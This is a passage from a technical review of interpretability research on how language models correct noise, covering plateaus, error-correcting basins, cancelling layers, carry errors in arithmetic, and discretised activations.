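Besides plateaus, the theory makes the more specific prediction that a network that corrects interference should be more sensitive along feature directions than along other directions, because it has to suppress disturbances in general while still responding to its features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

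They first needed directions that were likely to be features. To get one for gender, they averaged the differences between activations for matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 contrastive directions this way, including ones for sentiment, wealth, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. They then rotated an activation at layer 2 towards one of these directions and measured how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that moves the later activation by more than a set threshold.

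Next they rotated towards mixtures of two directions, such as wealth and gender. Let x be the distance that the disturbance goes along the first direction, as a fraction of the distance that breaks the plateau in that direction alone, and let y be the same for the second. They found that the mixtures that only just break the plateau lie close to a curve called a superellipse:

x^p + y^p = 1

If p = 2, the curve is a circle. Every mixture then breaks the plateau at the same total length as the pure directions, so neither pure direction is special. For example, a disturbance of 0.6 along one direction and 0.8 along the other has a total length of 1 and breaks the plateau, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. As p grows, the curve bulges towards a square. In the limit, each direction has its own threshold, and a mixture breaks the plateau only when x or y reaches 1 by itself.

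When p = 2, the network cannot be more sensitive to every feature than to every mixture of features, even if its sensitivity varies between directions. The response then depends on a weighted sum of squares, which has at most as many independent directions as the residual stream has dimensions, and in superposition there are more features than that. The network would also be more sensitive to some mixtures of its highly sensitive features than to its least sensitive feature.

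The table gives the exponents for Gemma-2-9B. The last column, calculated from the median, shows how much farther an even mixture has to go than a pure direction to break the plateau.

| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
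| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Averaged differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Main directions of variation | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The averaged differences between unrelated activations are the most demanding control. The researchers built them just like contrastive directions, except that the paired texts had no concept in common. Their exponent stayed near 2, so the effect seems to depend on meaning. Contrastive directions also had exponents above 2 in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, at other layers, and with other measures of the response. The means ranged from 2.24 to 2.63.

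The effect is consistent but small. If each of two features broke the plateau at 30 degrees, an even mixture of them would break it at about 31.5 degrees with p = 2.3, and at 45 degrees with independent thresholds. Language models are therefore much closer to treating features and mixtures of features alike than to having a separate threshold for each feature.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. When they rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily to 2. They also tested a toy network that uses 1,024 neurons to remove noise from thousands of known features. Its true feature directions had exponents of 3 to 3.4, and directions that overlapped with them by about 0.8 had exponents of 2.3 to 2.6, much like those in the language models. This makes it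 plausible that the effect in language models is stronger than measured. But the toy network has only two layers and on/off features, and the researchers put little weight on its exact values. Even an exponent of 3.4 would mean only 15 per cent extra distance.

A high exponent p isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary attempts to find features by maximising p, the researchers found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features.

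The exponent also can't distinguish level restoration from filtering. The researchers set the threshold at half the largest movement that the less responsive direction produces, so even a response with no flat part would have a "plateau-breaking angle" and an exponent. Rotating a generic prompt's activation towards Japanese or Haskell also mostly introduces a feature that was absent. A filter that removes weak readings would respond more readily to pure directions in such a test, because a mixture gives each feature only part of the push. It could do this without changing the strength of any active feature.

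Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider that the clean-up may not follow fixed directions. Real activations may lie on curved surfaces, as they do for character counts, and the model may push a disturbed activation back to the surface. It would then remove disturbances that move the activation off the surface and keep those that move it along the surface, so the directions it removes would vary from point to point.

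### Attracting basins

In the study of systems that change over time, an attractor is a state that nearby states move towards, and its basin is the set of all states that end up there. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They drew a circle through an activation, passed every point on it through a block of layers, and measured how fast the output moved as the input moved around the circle. Where the output moves slowly, the layers squeeze neighbouring activations together. They call a slow stretch between two faster ones a basin.

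A single layer also produced slow stretches around random activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones, so basins alone do not distinguish real activations from artificial ones. When the circle passed through two activations and the block had several layers, two real activations had a fast stretch between them, which Finlayson and colleagues call a velocity barrier, while two artificial ones generally shared a basin.

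Real activations also grew longer as they passed through the layers, while artificial ones shrank in many layers. A layer can shrink an activation only if its output points partly in the opposite direction. The table shows how well each property separated real activations from artificial ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Property | Artificial activations | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
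|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier between two activations | Same averages and correlations | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Barrier between two activations | Shuffled real values | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| Growth in length, best layer | Same averages and correlations | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.965 |
| Growth in length, best layer | Shuffled real values | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.998 |

As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth approached that of real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction that moves activations back to natural regions. But normal growth doesn't mean an activation has returned to the right value. A language model could move a disturbed activation into a natural region that corresponds to a different meaning, just as a logic gate can restore a badly disturbed bit to the wrong level.

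Steering provides evidence that basins affect behaviour. To steer a model, researchers add a vector to its activations, for example the difference between the average activations for Chinese and English text. Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek at layer 16 of Llama. They reasoned that steering fails when it undershoots or overshoots the Chinese basin, so they chose the steering strength that moved each activation to the basin's slowest point. The table gives the share of predicted tokens that were Chinese when the model read English text.

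| Steering strength | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference between the averages | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Best fixed strength | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Slowest point of the basin | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each activation | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Aiming for the basin beat the best fixed steering strength by 1 to 3 percentage points. The gain is modest, but the method needed no tuning, so the basins predict where steering works.

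They also found two basins along the direction for refusing a request. Llama 3 8B Instruct normally answers "Why is the sky blue?", but it refused after they moved the activation for only the first token of its response into the refusal basin. The activations for later tokens fell into that basin without further steering. Since the model reads its own earlier tokens, those words may have kept later activations in the basin, so this doesn't show that the layers kept them there.

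The language and refusal basins are the most suggestive evidence for level restoration. They lie along a feature's own direction, and the layers compress activations within each basin and stretch the space between basins, as would happen with a two-level signal. But the compression is relative to the barrier, and Finlayson and colleagues did not show that different starting strengths in one basin converge on the same final strength.

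*Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) defines basins by whether the output stays effectively the same, and notes that this depends on how a researcher measures the output and how much change they treat as negligible. The borders of a basin therefore also depend on these choices, whereas the next gate's input limits fix the noise margin of a logic chip.

### Layers that cancel each other

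The experiments so far disturbed the models from outside. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found cancellation in undisturbed models by comparing the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, these vectors pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, the later layer removes about a fifth of what the earlier one added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other this way.

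The pattern comes from training. It was absent from OLMo 7B after 5 per cent of its training, began to appear by 21 per cent and then became stronger. GPT-2 and Phi have plateaus without the pattern, so plateaus do not depend on it.

To find out what the later layer removes, Patrawala and colleagues estimated its response to small changes in each of the 50 strongest components of the earlier layer's output. The responses formed two groups, around −1 and around 0.5. A response of −1 means the layer cancels the component, while a response of 0.5 means it increases the component by half. The layer therefore acts as a direction filter, removing some directions and keeping others, although it also amplifies some of those it keeps.

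The researchers then scaled the earlier layer's output between zero and twice its normal size. The later layer's opposition rose in a nearly straight line, whereas level restoration would need a curve with flat steps. At zero, the later layer often reversed and supplied some of what was missing. An engineer would probably compare this response with negative feedback, which analog amplifiers use to reduce errors without discrete levels, though Patrawala and colleagues don't make that comparison.

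Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. Cancellation was most common at numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on the surrounding text. A line break had about 12 cancellations on its way through Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 8 for the word "sustainability". The researchers did not test the hypothesis directly. If it is correct, the layers are removing unsuitable candidates rather than noise, and a network would need to do this even if its features never interfered.

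### Changing a feature that is already active

Most of these experiments add something new to an activation or change many features at once. Changing the strength of one active feature would test level restoration more directly. Gupta and colleagues' weekday experiment came closer, but it didn't cover graded quantities.

A researcher could compare two contrastive directions that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have already built, one for French text and one for sentiment. Whether a text is in French is nearly a yes-or-no question, while sentiment comes in degrees. The researcher could weaken each feature by 5, 10 and 20 per cent at an early layer, in texts where it is active, and measure its strength near the output. If the model only filters directions, both features should be proportionally weaker there. If it restores levels where the meaning is discrete, French should return to nearly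 full strength and sentiment should not.

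## Do arithmetic errors occur where a noisy value crosses a threshold?

The mistakes a model makes without intervention are also evidence about its mechanism. If the mechanism rounds a noisy value, it should fail mostly where that value is close to a threshold. Addition is a good test because a researcher can calculate how close each digit is to a carry before looking at the model's answers.

### The carry potential

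People usually add from right to left, but a language model writes its answer from left to right. Before it writes the hundreds digit of 248 + 351, it needs to know whether the tens and units will produce a carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that the model forms a continuous estimate of what the columns to the right add up to, then rounds it down to a whole carry. They call the quantity it estimates the carry potential:

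Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on, without carries. In 248 + 351, the tens and the units each add up to 9, so the potential for the hundreds digit is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99. Rounding down gives a carry of 0, and the hundreds digit is 2 + 3 = 5. A disturbance of 0.01 raises the potential to 1, which creates a false carry and turns the 5 into a 6. In 222 + 333, the potential is 0.55, so a false carry would require a disturbance of 0.45.

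An engineer would call this an analog-to-digital converter whose noise margin is the distance to the nearest threshold. Wen and colleagues' own term is the "noisy quantization model". They assume that the model's estimate is Φ plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the chance of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term is the chance of losing a carry and the second is the chance of adding a false one.

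### Where addition errors occur

Wen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that writes one digit per token, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. It got about 28 per cent of the answers entirely right. The error rate was high when the carry potential was near a whole number and low in between. The formula fitted this curve with an R² of 0.80 and a noise level σ of about 0.05. The curves were similar for Qwen3-8B on 12-digit numbers (σ of about 0.05) and Gemma-3-4B-IT on ten-digit numbers (σ of about 0.07), with an R² of about 0.7 for both.

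The fit covers only digits that were wrong by 1, but these made up 93 per cent of the errors at the position the researchers studied most closely. The first and last digits of the answers did not follow the same curve.

The noise grew when the model added more numbers, reaching 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. The table shows the error rates the formula gives at these noise levels.

| Fractional part of Φ | Three numbers (σ = 0.05) | Four numbers (σ = 0.12) | Five numbers (σ = 0.25) |
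|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 4.6% |
| 0.90 | 2.3% | 20% | 34% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| 0.99 | 42% | 47% | 48% |

In one sum from the data, the model made a false carry. The correct answer to 651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401 is 1,315,288,899,060, but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The first wrong digit is the 9 in the millions place. The potential there was 0.899, so a false carry needed a disturbance of about 0.1, or two standard deviations.

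A logic-gate adder that made the same false carry would still have gotten the later digits right and written 1,315,289,899,060, which is off by a million. The model's answer has four wrong digits but is off by only 101,000, as one would expect from a graded sum. However, this is a single example, and the model had already written the wrong 9 when it produced the later digits.

"Noise" here means the error term, which represents everything the formula leaves out. It should not vary between runs, because the researchers always took the highest-scoring token, so the same sum should get the same answer every time. Wen and colleagues suggest that the error comes partly from attention spread over a long input and partly from the limited precision of superposition.

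### Changing the carry inside the model

A matching error curve does not prove that the model computes the carry potential, so Wen and colleagues also intervened on the last layer. They took sums whose column added up to 3 (ignoring tens), where a carry of 1 makes the answer 4 and a carry of 2 makes it 5. They found the direction from the average activation for a carry of 1 to the average for a carry of 2, then pushed individual activations along it. Two answers that were already wrong, with potentials of 1.96 and 2.00, flipped after pushes of about 0.1 and 0.3. Two correct answers, with potentials of 1.62 and 2.36, needed pushes of about 0.5 to flip.

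The noisy quantization model predicts this order, but the test is weak. The same direction also raises the score of "5" relative to "4", so an answer will flip easily whenever those two scores are nearly equal, whether or not the model has estimated a carry potential. Pushing the activations at an earlier layer, before the model has selected a digit, would be more informative. Layer 24 of 36 was the first at which the researchers' probes could read the column sum and the carry well.

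In another experiment, the researchers found that the carry was the less reliable part of the calculation. They trained one probe to read the column's own digit sum from the last layer and another to read the carry potential. They replaced the model's digit whenever it differed from the digit calculated from the two probes' readings, then repeated this with the true value in place of one probe's reading.

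| Source of the column sum | Source of the carry | Digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Probe | 86.7% |
| True value | Probe | 90.5% |
| Probe | True value | 96.0% |

Supplying the true carry helped much more than supplying the true column sum. The correction also worked better when it allowed for some uncertainty in the estimated potential. With a tolerance of 0.1 on either side, it raised the model's accuracy from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent.

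These results show that the model has trouble with carries, but not that it represents them as continuous values. A probe trained to read the carry directly as 0, 1 or 2 was right 96.8 per cent of the time, while one trained to read the potential was right 92.1 per cent of the time after its output was rounded down. If the model rounds its estimate before the last layer, the discrete carry should be easier to read there, so the comparison does not rule out a continuous estimate in earlier layers.

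### Near-carries in larger models

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found similar mistakes in much larger models. They asked Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B to add pairs of random numbers with 1 to 100 digits. Every model became less accurate as the numbers got longer. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, and its remaining errors came from not running the code or miscopying its output. Stronger models now exist, so the kinds of error matter more here than the error rates.

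A near-carry (the paper's term is "close carry") is a column that adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry it receives. A model makes a near-carry error if it carries a 1 from a 9 or fails to carry from a 10. In Wen and colleagues' terms, near-carries are the columns with a carry potential between 0.9 and 1.1. The other common mistake was misalignment, in which the model added the numbers as if one had been shifted sideways.

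The two kinds accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude's errors were near-carries, but most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. A misaligned sum combines the wrong digits, so rounding a noisy carry cannot explain it. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits. Noisy quantization therefore explains at most a minority of the errors in some of these models.

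Bie and colleagues proposed a simpler model of near-carries than Wen and colleagues did. In it, each near-carry independently has the same probability p of going wrong, so a sum with n near-carries is correct with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.05 and 15 near-carries, this is 46 per cent.

To test the model, they selected sums with exactly 15 near-carries, which typically had about 75 digits. They chose p to match each language model's overall error rate, then counted how many near-carries it got right before its first mistake. The prediction fitted Gemma 3 27B particularly well and was often close for the other language models, but several of them made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last near-carry.

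This success is compatible with a noisy threshold. With σ = 0.05, the risk at a near-carry ranges from about 2 per cent at a potential of 0.9 to 50 per cent at exactly 1, and averages around 20 per cent. Counting near-carries pools these different risks, which can then look like one constant risk. Sorting near-carries by their potential would show whether the risk rises towards the whole number, as Wen and colleagues' formula requires, or stays flat.

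### Looking only one digit ahead

A model could also make mistakes near carries because its algorithm is wrong. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that language models predict each carry using only the next column to the right. When two numbers are added, a column whose digits add up to 8 or less never produces a carry, and one whose digits add up to 10 or more always does. If the digits add up to 9, the carry depends on columns further right, which the model doesn't use, so its prediction is in effect a guess.

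The tests covered Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. On sums of two three-digit numbers, Mistral and Gemma usually got the hundreds digit right when the tens digits alone determined the carry. They had much more trouble when the tens digits added up to 9, because the carry then depended on the units digits. While these two models were writing the hundreds digit, probes could identify the answer's units digit less than 24 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Llama-3 writes three digits in a single token, but it had the same difficulty with carries that crossed from one token to the next.

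Baeumel and colleagues calculated that their rule would get 97.4 per cent of hundreds digits right, close to the 94.6 to 98.0 per cent they measured, but they treated all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, the tens add up to 9 one time in ten, so guessing whether to carry in those cases would get 95 per cent of hundreds digits right overall. Gemma got 97.1 to 98.0 per cent right, which suggests that it uses at least some information from the units.

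The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. If a model adding three numbers knew the sum of the next column exactly and assumed an average value for everything beyond it, it would typically misjudge the carry potential by 0.05. The sum of three random digits in the first column it averages over has a standard deviation of about 5, and the potential divides that sum by 100. Wen and colleagues fitted the same amount of noise, so their "noise" could come from the digits that the model ignores. The match disappears with four and five numbers, where the same calculation gives 0.058 and 0.065, well below the fitted 0.12 and 0.25.

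Carefully chosen sums could separate the explanations:

| Sum | Tens column | Potential for the hundreds digit | Errors if the model looks one digit ahead | Errors if σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 + 240 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 149 + 249 | 8 | 0.98 | 0% | 34% |

In 150 + 240, the tens column alone doesn't determine whether there is a carry into the hundreds, but the potential is two standard deviations from the threshold. The tens column does rule out a carry in 149 + 249, where the potential is almost 1. No one appears to have published such a comparison. The result could also be mixed, with the model reading the next column well and the one after it poorly.

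### Multiplication errors that keep their parity

Multiplication also depends on carries, but its errors look different. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, from 1-digit × 1-digit up to 3-digit × 4-digit. They fitted the noisy quantization formula to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on products of two-digit numbers and got an R² of −1.74. A negative R² means the fitted formula predicts the error rates less accurately than their average does.

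The carry potential may be the wrong quantity for multiplication. To multiply 99 by 99 by hand, a person adds 81, 81 and a carry of 8 in the tens column, which makes 170, and carries 17. The carry is never more than 2 when adding three numbers. A model that multiplies in a similar way also has to compute several partial products before adding them, and any of those products could be wrong.

The wrong digits also followed a different pattern from Wen and colleagues' addition data, where 93 per cent of errors were off by one. Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and 92.7 per cent of them had the right parity (even when the correct digit was even, odd when it was odd). Random errors would keep the parity only 44.4 per cent of the time, because four of the nine wrong digits share the parity of the right one. An error of 1 always changes the parity, so at most 7.3 per cent of Qwen3.5-2B's errors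 can have been off by one.

| Model, from most to least accurate | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

The pattern is strong in one model, weaker in two related ones and absent in the other two. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the Llama and Gemma models may have been too inaccurate to show it. In Qwen3.5-2B, the pattern also did not extend to the highest columns. There, 64 per cent of the wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85 per cent in the hundred-thousands column were off by one, as expected from a noisy carry, although only the largest products have digits in those columns.

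Noise could still be responsible for the parity pattern. Parity has the widest noise margin on Kantamneni and Tegmark's number helix, so it should survive noise that obscures the exact digit. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that sharpening such wave-like representations can reduce arithmetic errors, which also suggests that their precision matters.

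The sizes of the even errors would help to test this, since the parity rate alone is compatible with two explanations. If noise moves a digit around the circle with period 10 while its parity stays fixed, most wrong digits should be 2 away from the right one. If the model has kept only the digit's parity, the wrong digits should be spread evenly over the four other digits of that parity.

### Many rough rules

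A collection of rough rules could also get the parity right and the digit wrong. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that many of the individual neurons important for arithmetic in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. Each rule raises the score of the right answer, 158, only slightly, but together they make it the highest. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

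About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to compute most answers in Llama3-8B, and the researchers could match 91 per cent of these neurons to a rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that rule applied, and by less on problems where it did not.

To find out why the method sometimes fails, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rule neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but their total support for the right answer was slightly lower. This is closer to a noisy threshold than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests, because the rules add graded amounts to each answer's score, and the model errs when the right answer's lead is too small.

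The two explanations differ mainly in the wrong answers they predict. A noisy carry changes one digit by 1. With a collection of rules, the most likely wrong answer is the number that satisfies most of the same rules as the correct one. If the correct answer is 158, this could be 168, which is also even, ends in 8 and lies between 150 and 180. Researchers could use a model's rules to list its likely wrong answers in advance, then compare them with its actual mistakes.

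Both explanations could be correct, each for different models. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that write numbers up to some limit as single tokens, and they caution that models that write numbers digit by digit might work differently. Wen and colleagues studied only models that write digit by digit.

Accurate representations do not guarantee a good method either. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a Llama-3.2-1B model fine-tuned on arithmetic. Its representations of digits improved, but its accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits than those in training. The model seems to have learned a procedure that works only within its training range, although noise that grows with length could also cause the collapse.

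### Errors that build up with length

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) presents a theory in which noise grows with the length of a calculation. At each step, attention should select a few relevant tokens and ignore the rest, but the irrelevant tokens also get a little weight. The resulting errors add up, and the model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold.

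To turn this into a formula, they compare the model with an ideal one that never makes mistakes. The difference between their outputs is an error vector with q independent components. For a task of length c, each component of the largest error vector is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance s²c². The answer is wrong if this vector is longer than a threshold τ. The accuracy is then

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), with r = qs²/τ²

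where Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. In other words, a is the probability that the squares of q standard normal variables add up to less than q/(rc²).

The parameter q is the number of directions in which errors can plausibly push the output, so it should roughly reflect how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. The parameter r is a noise rate. The average squared error reaches the squared threshold when c = 1/√r, so with r = 0.0001, accuracy should collapse at a length around 100. The table compares this model with one in which every step has the same independent risk of error, chosen so that both give the same accuracy at length 100.

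| Length | Accumulated error (q = 4, r = 0.0001) | Constant risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 88% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 77% |
| 100 | 59% | 59% |
| 200 | 9% | 35% |

Accumulated error leaves accuracy almost perfect on short tasks but makes it fall steeply on longer ones, as one would expect from a system with a noise margin. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the reliability on short tasks to the model choosing a token at each step, which removes small errors.

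They tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which could write out their reasoning. The eight tasks were reversing a list, repeatedly multiplying and adding, choosing the non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed method, binary addition and multiplication. The formula fitted most combinations of model and task well, whereas one that assumed a constant risk of error per token did not.

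The constant risk had worked for Bie and colleagues, but they tested it only on sums that had 15 near-carries and were typically about the same length. If the risk at each near-carry rises with the length of the sum, both results could be right. Estimating p separately for short and long sums would show whether it does.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, so that no single noise rate applies. When the model was prompted to split the numbers into digits, add them in pairs and then carry, its accuracy did follow the formula. But the fitted q was only 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

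How the error grows is also uncertain. A variance that grows in proportion to c, as it would if the errors were independent, fits about as well as one that grows with c². The researchers chose c² because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret. So the data support a growing error with a threshold better than they support growth with c² in particular.

The results also show that lack of a correct algorithm cannot be the only reason models fail. The prompts for the Tower of Hanoi and the task with non-adjacent numbers included a correct algorithm, although the models might not have followed it. Accuracy still fell with length, roughly along the predicted curve.

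If attention to the wrong digits causes the errors, labelling the digits should help. Raju and Netrapalli tested this by having models multiply 7,869 by increasingly long numbers. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to write each number as a polynomial, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, and then multiply the polynomials. This labels each digit with its place. With this prompt, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary one. Flash's noise rate r fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, so the length 1/√r rose from about 7 digits to 16.

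The polynomial prompt also changes the steps of the calculation, since in the ordinary prompt the model is told to list partial products and then add them. The improvement could therefore come from the new steps rather than the labels. Testing a prompt with the same polynomial steps but no label on each coefficient would separate the two effects.

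## What is lost when activations and weights are rounded?

Researchers can look for signs of rounding in a model's mistakes, or they can round its signals themselves. Replacing each graded signal with one of a few fixed values should reduce accuracy only slightly if features are either on or off, but noticeably if later computation depends on exact strengths.

### Replacing activations with fixed codes

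In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) gave language models a library of fixed vectors, called codes. Their method finds the k codes closest in direction to the output of an attention head or MLP, then replaces that output with their sum. Each code is either added at full length or left out, so its strength cannot vary. They then trained the models further under this restriction.

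The table gives results for a 24-layer model with 410 million weights, tested on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Loss (nats) | Tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million weights, no codes | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| Same, 64 codes per attention head | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| Same, 8 codes per attention head | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| Same, 100 codes per MLP | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 160 million weights, no codes | 2.72 | 46.8% |

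Rounding each head to eight codes typically lowered the probability the model assigned to the right token by 28 per cent. This left the model about as good as an ordinary one with 160 million weights. Rounding the MLPs to 100 codes reduced performance more, although it did not hurt performance in a one-layer model trained on children's stories.

Tamkin and colleagues also used a task with no continuous quantities. A simple machine moved at random between 100 numbered states, and a four-layer transformer learned to continue the sequence. The original transformer made legal moves 96.8 per cent of the time. With one code per attention head, the figure was 96.4 per cent, but with one code per MLP as well, it fell to 63.7 per cent. It took 128 codes at each place to bring it back to 95.8 per cent. Individual codes represented states, since swapping the MLPs' codes for those of another state made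 the transformer continue as if the machine were in that state.

The extra training limits what these results show about ordinary models. In preliminary tests, Tamkin and colleagues trained only the codes, leaving the model's weights unchanged, and the model performed much worse. A network can learn to work with discrete codes, but before the extra training this one apparently used information that the codes don't preserve. The versions with many codes are also far from Boolean, because different mixtures of 64 codes can approximate many levels of the same quantity.

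### Features without strengths

A sparse autoencoder gives each active feature a strength. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained versions in which every feature is either 0 or 1, and did the same for transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. Inserting the binary versions into a small language model raised its loss more than inserting the ordinary versions did.

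Some of the information in the features' strengths was hard to interpret. One ordinary feature responded to documentation in Python code in the top 70 per cent of its range, but to unrelated text at lower strengths. A binary feature's meaning can't vary with its strength, and the binary features were easier to explain on average. But some of them were active extremely often, the most frequent on over half of all tokens, while no ordinary feature was active on more than 10 per cent. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information from weak activations had moved into these frequent features, which were mostly uninterpretable. When they weighted each feature by how often it was active, the ordinary features were slightly easier to explain.

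For some purposes, it was enough to know whether a feature was present, without its strength. After further training, Quirke and colleagues used small sets of features to detect concepts in text. The binary transcoder did better at three of the four layers tested, scoring 67.8 against 60.4 at layer 9, for example. So a feature's strength seems to matter less for recognising a concept than for reproducing what the model does with it. Even these binary transcoders had a continuous part, a direct linear connection from the MLP's input to its output. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes another binary design, for which the researchers had to estimate strengths separately before they could use a standard method of labelling features.

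Two levels is the coarsest rounding. A more informative experiment would allow 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels per feature and record the loss each time. If the loss stopped falling after two levels, the features would be Boolean for practical purposes. If the loss kept falling up to 16 levels, the model would be using about four bits of each feature's strength.

### Removing a feature or doubling it

Changing one feature at a time avoids retraining the model. Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, found in 2024 that removing a sparse autoencoder feature affected the model's performance much more than doubling its strength, according to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*.

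The Boolean reading predicts that removing a feature will change the output more than doubling it, because a doubled feature is still on. In a purely linear system, the two changes would have equal and opposite effects. But unequal effects can also arise without any gate. Suppose two tokens would be equally likely, except that a feature adds 3 to the score of the correct one. The softmax then gives that token a probability of 95 per cent. Doubling the feature raises this to 99.8 per cent, while removing it lowers it to 50 per cent. Removal changes the probability about ten times as much, even though the feature's contribution to the score is proportional to its strength.

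Lindsey also found that weakening features changed the output almost as much as removing them. This is hard to reconcile with the Boolean reading, because a feature with a wide noise margin could lose part of its strength and still count as on. Either the threshold is just below the feature's usual strength, or the output changes gradually below that strength and levels off above it. Measuring the output at many strengths between zero and double the usual one would distinguish these, since a threshold would produce a sudden step.

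### Extracting programs from networks

A stricter test is to replace a whole network with a discrete program. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in the 1990s were already extracting finite automata from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden state after each. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them.

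In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the extraction. They searched for a small recurrent network that solved each task perfectly, simplified its weights, and looked for hidden states that could stand for bits or whole numbers. For example, if the states were at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap would be a multiple of 1.5, so the method could relabel them 1, 2, 4 and 5. The method then searched for the shortest formula describing each update and wrote the result as Python code.

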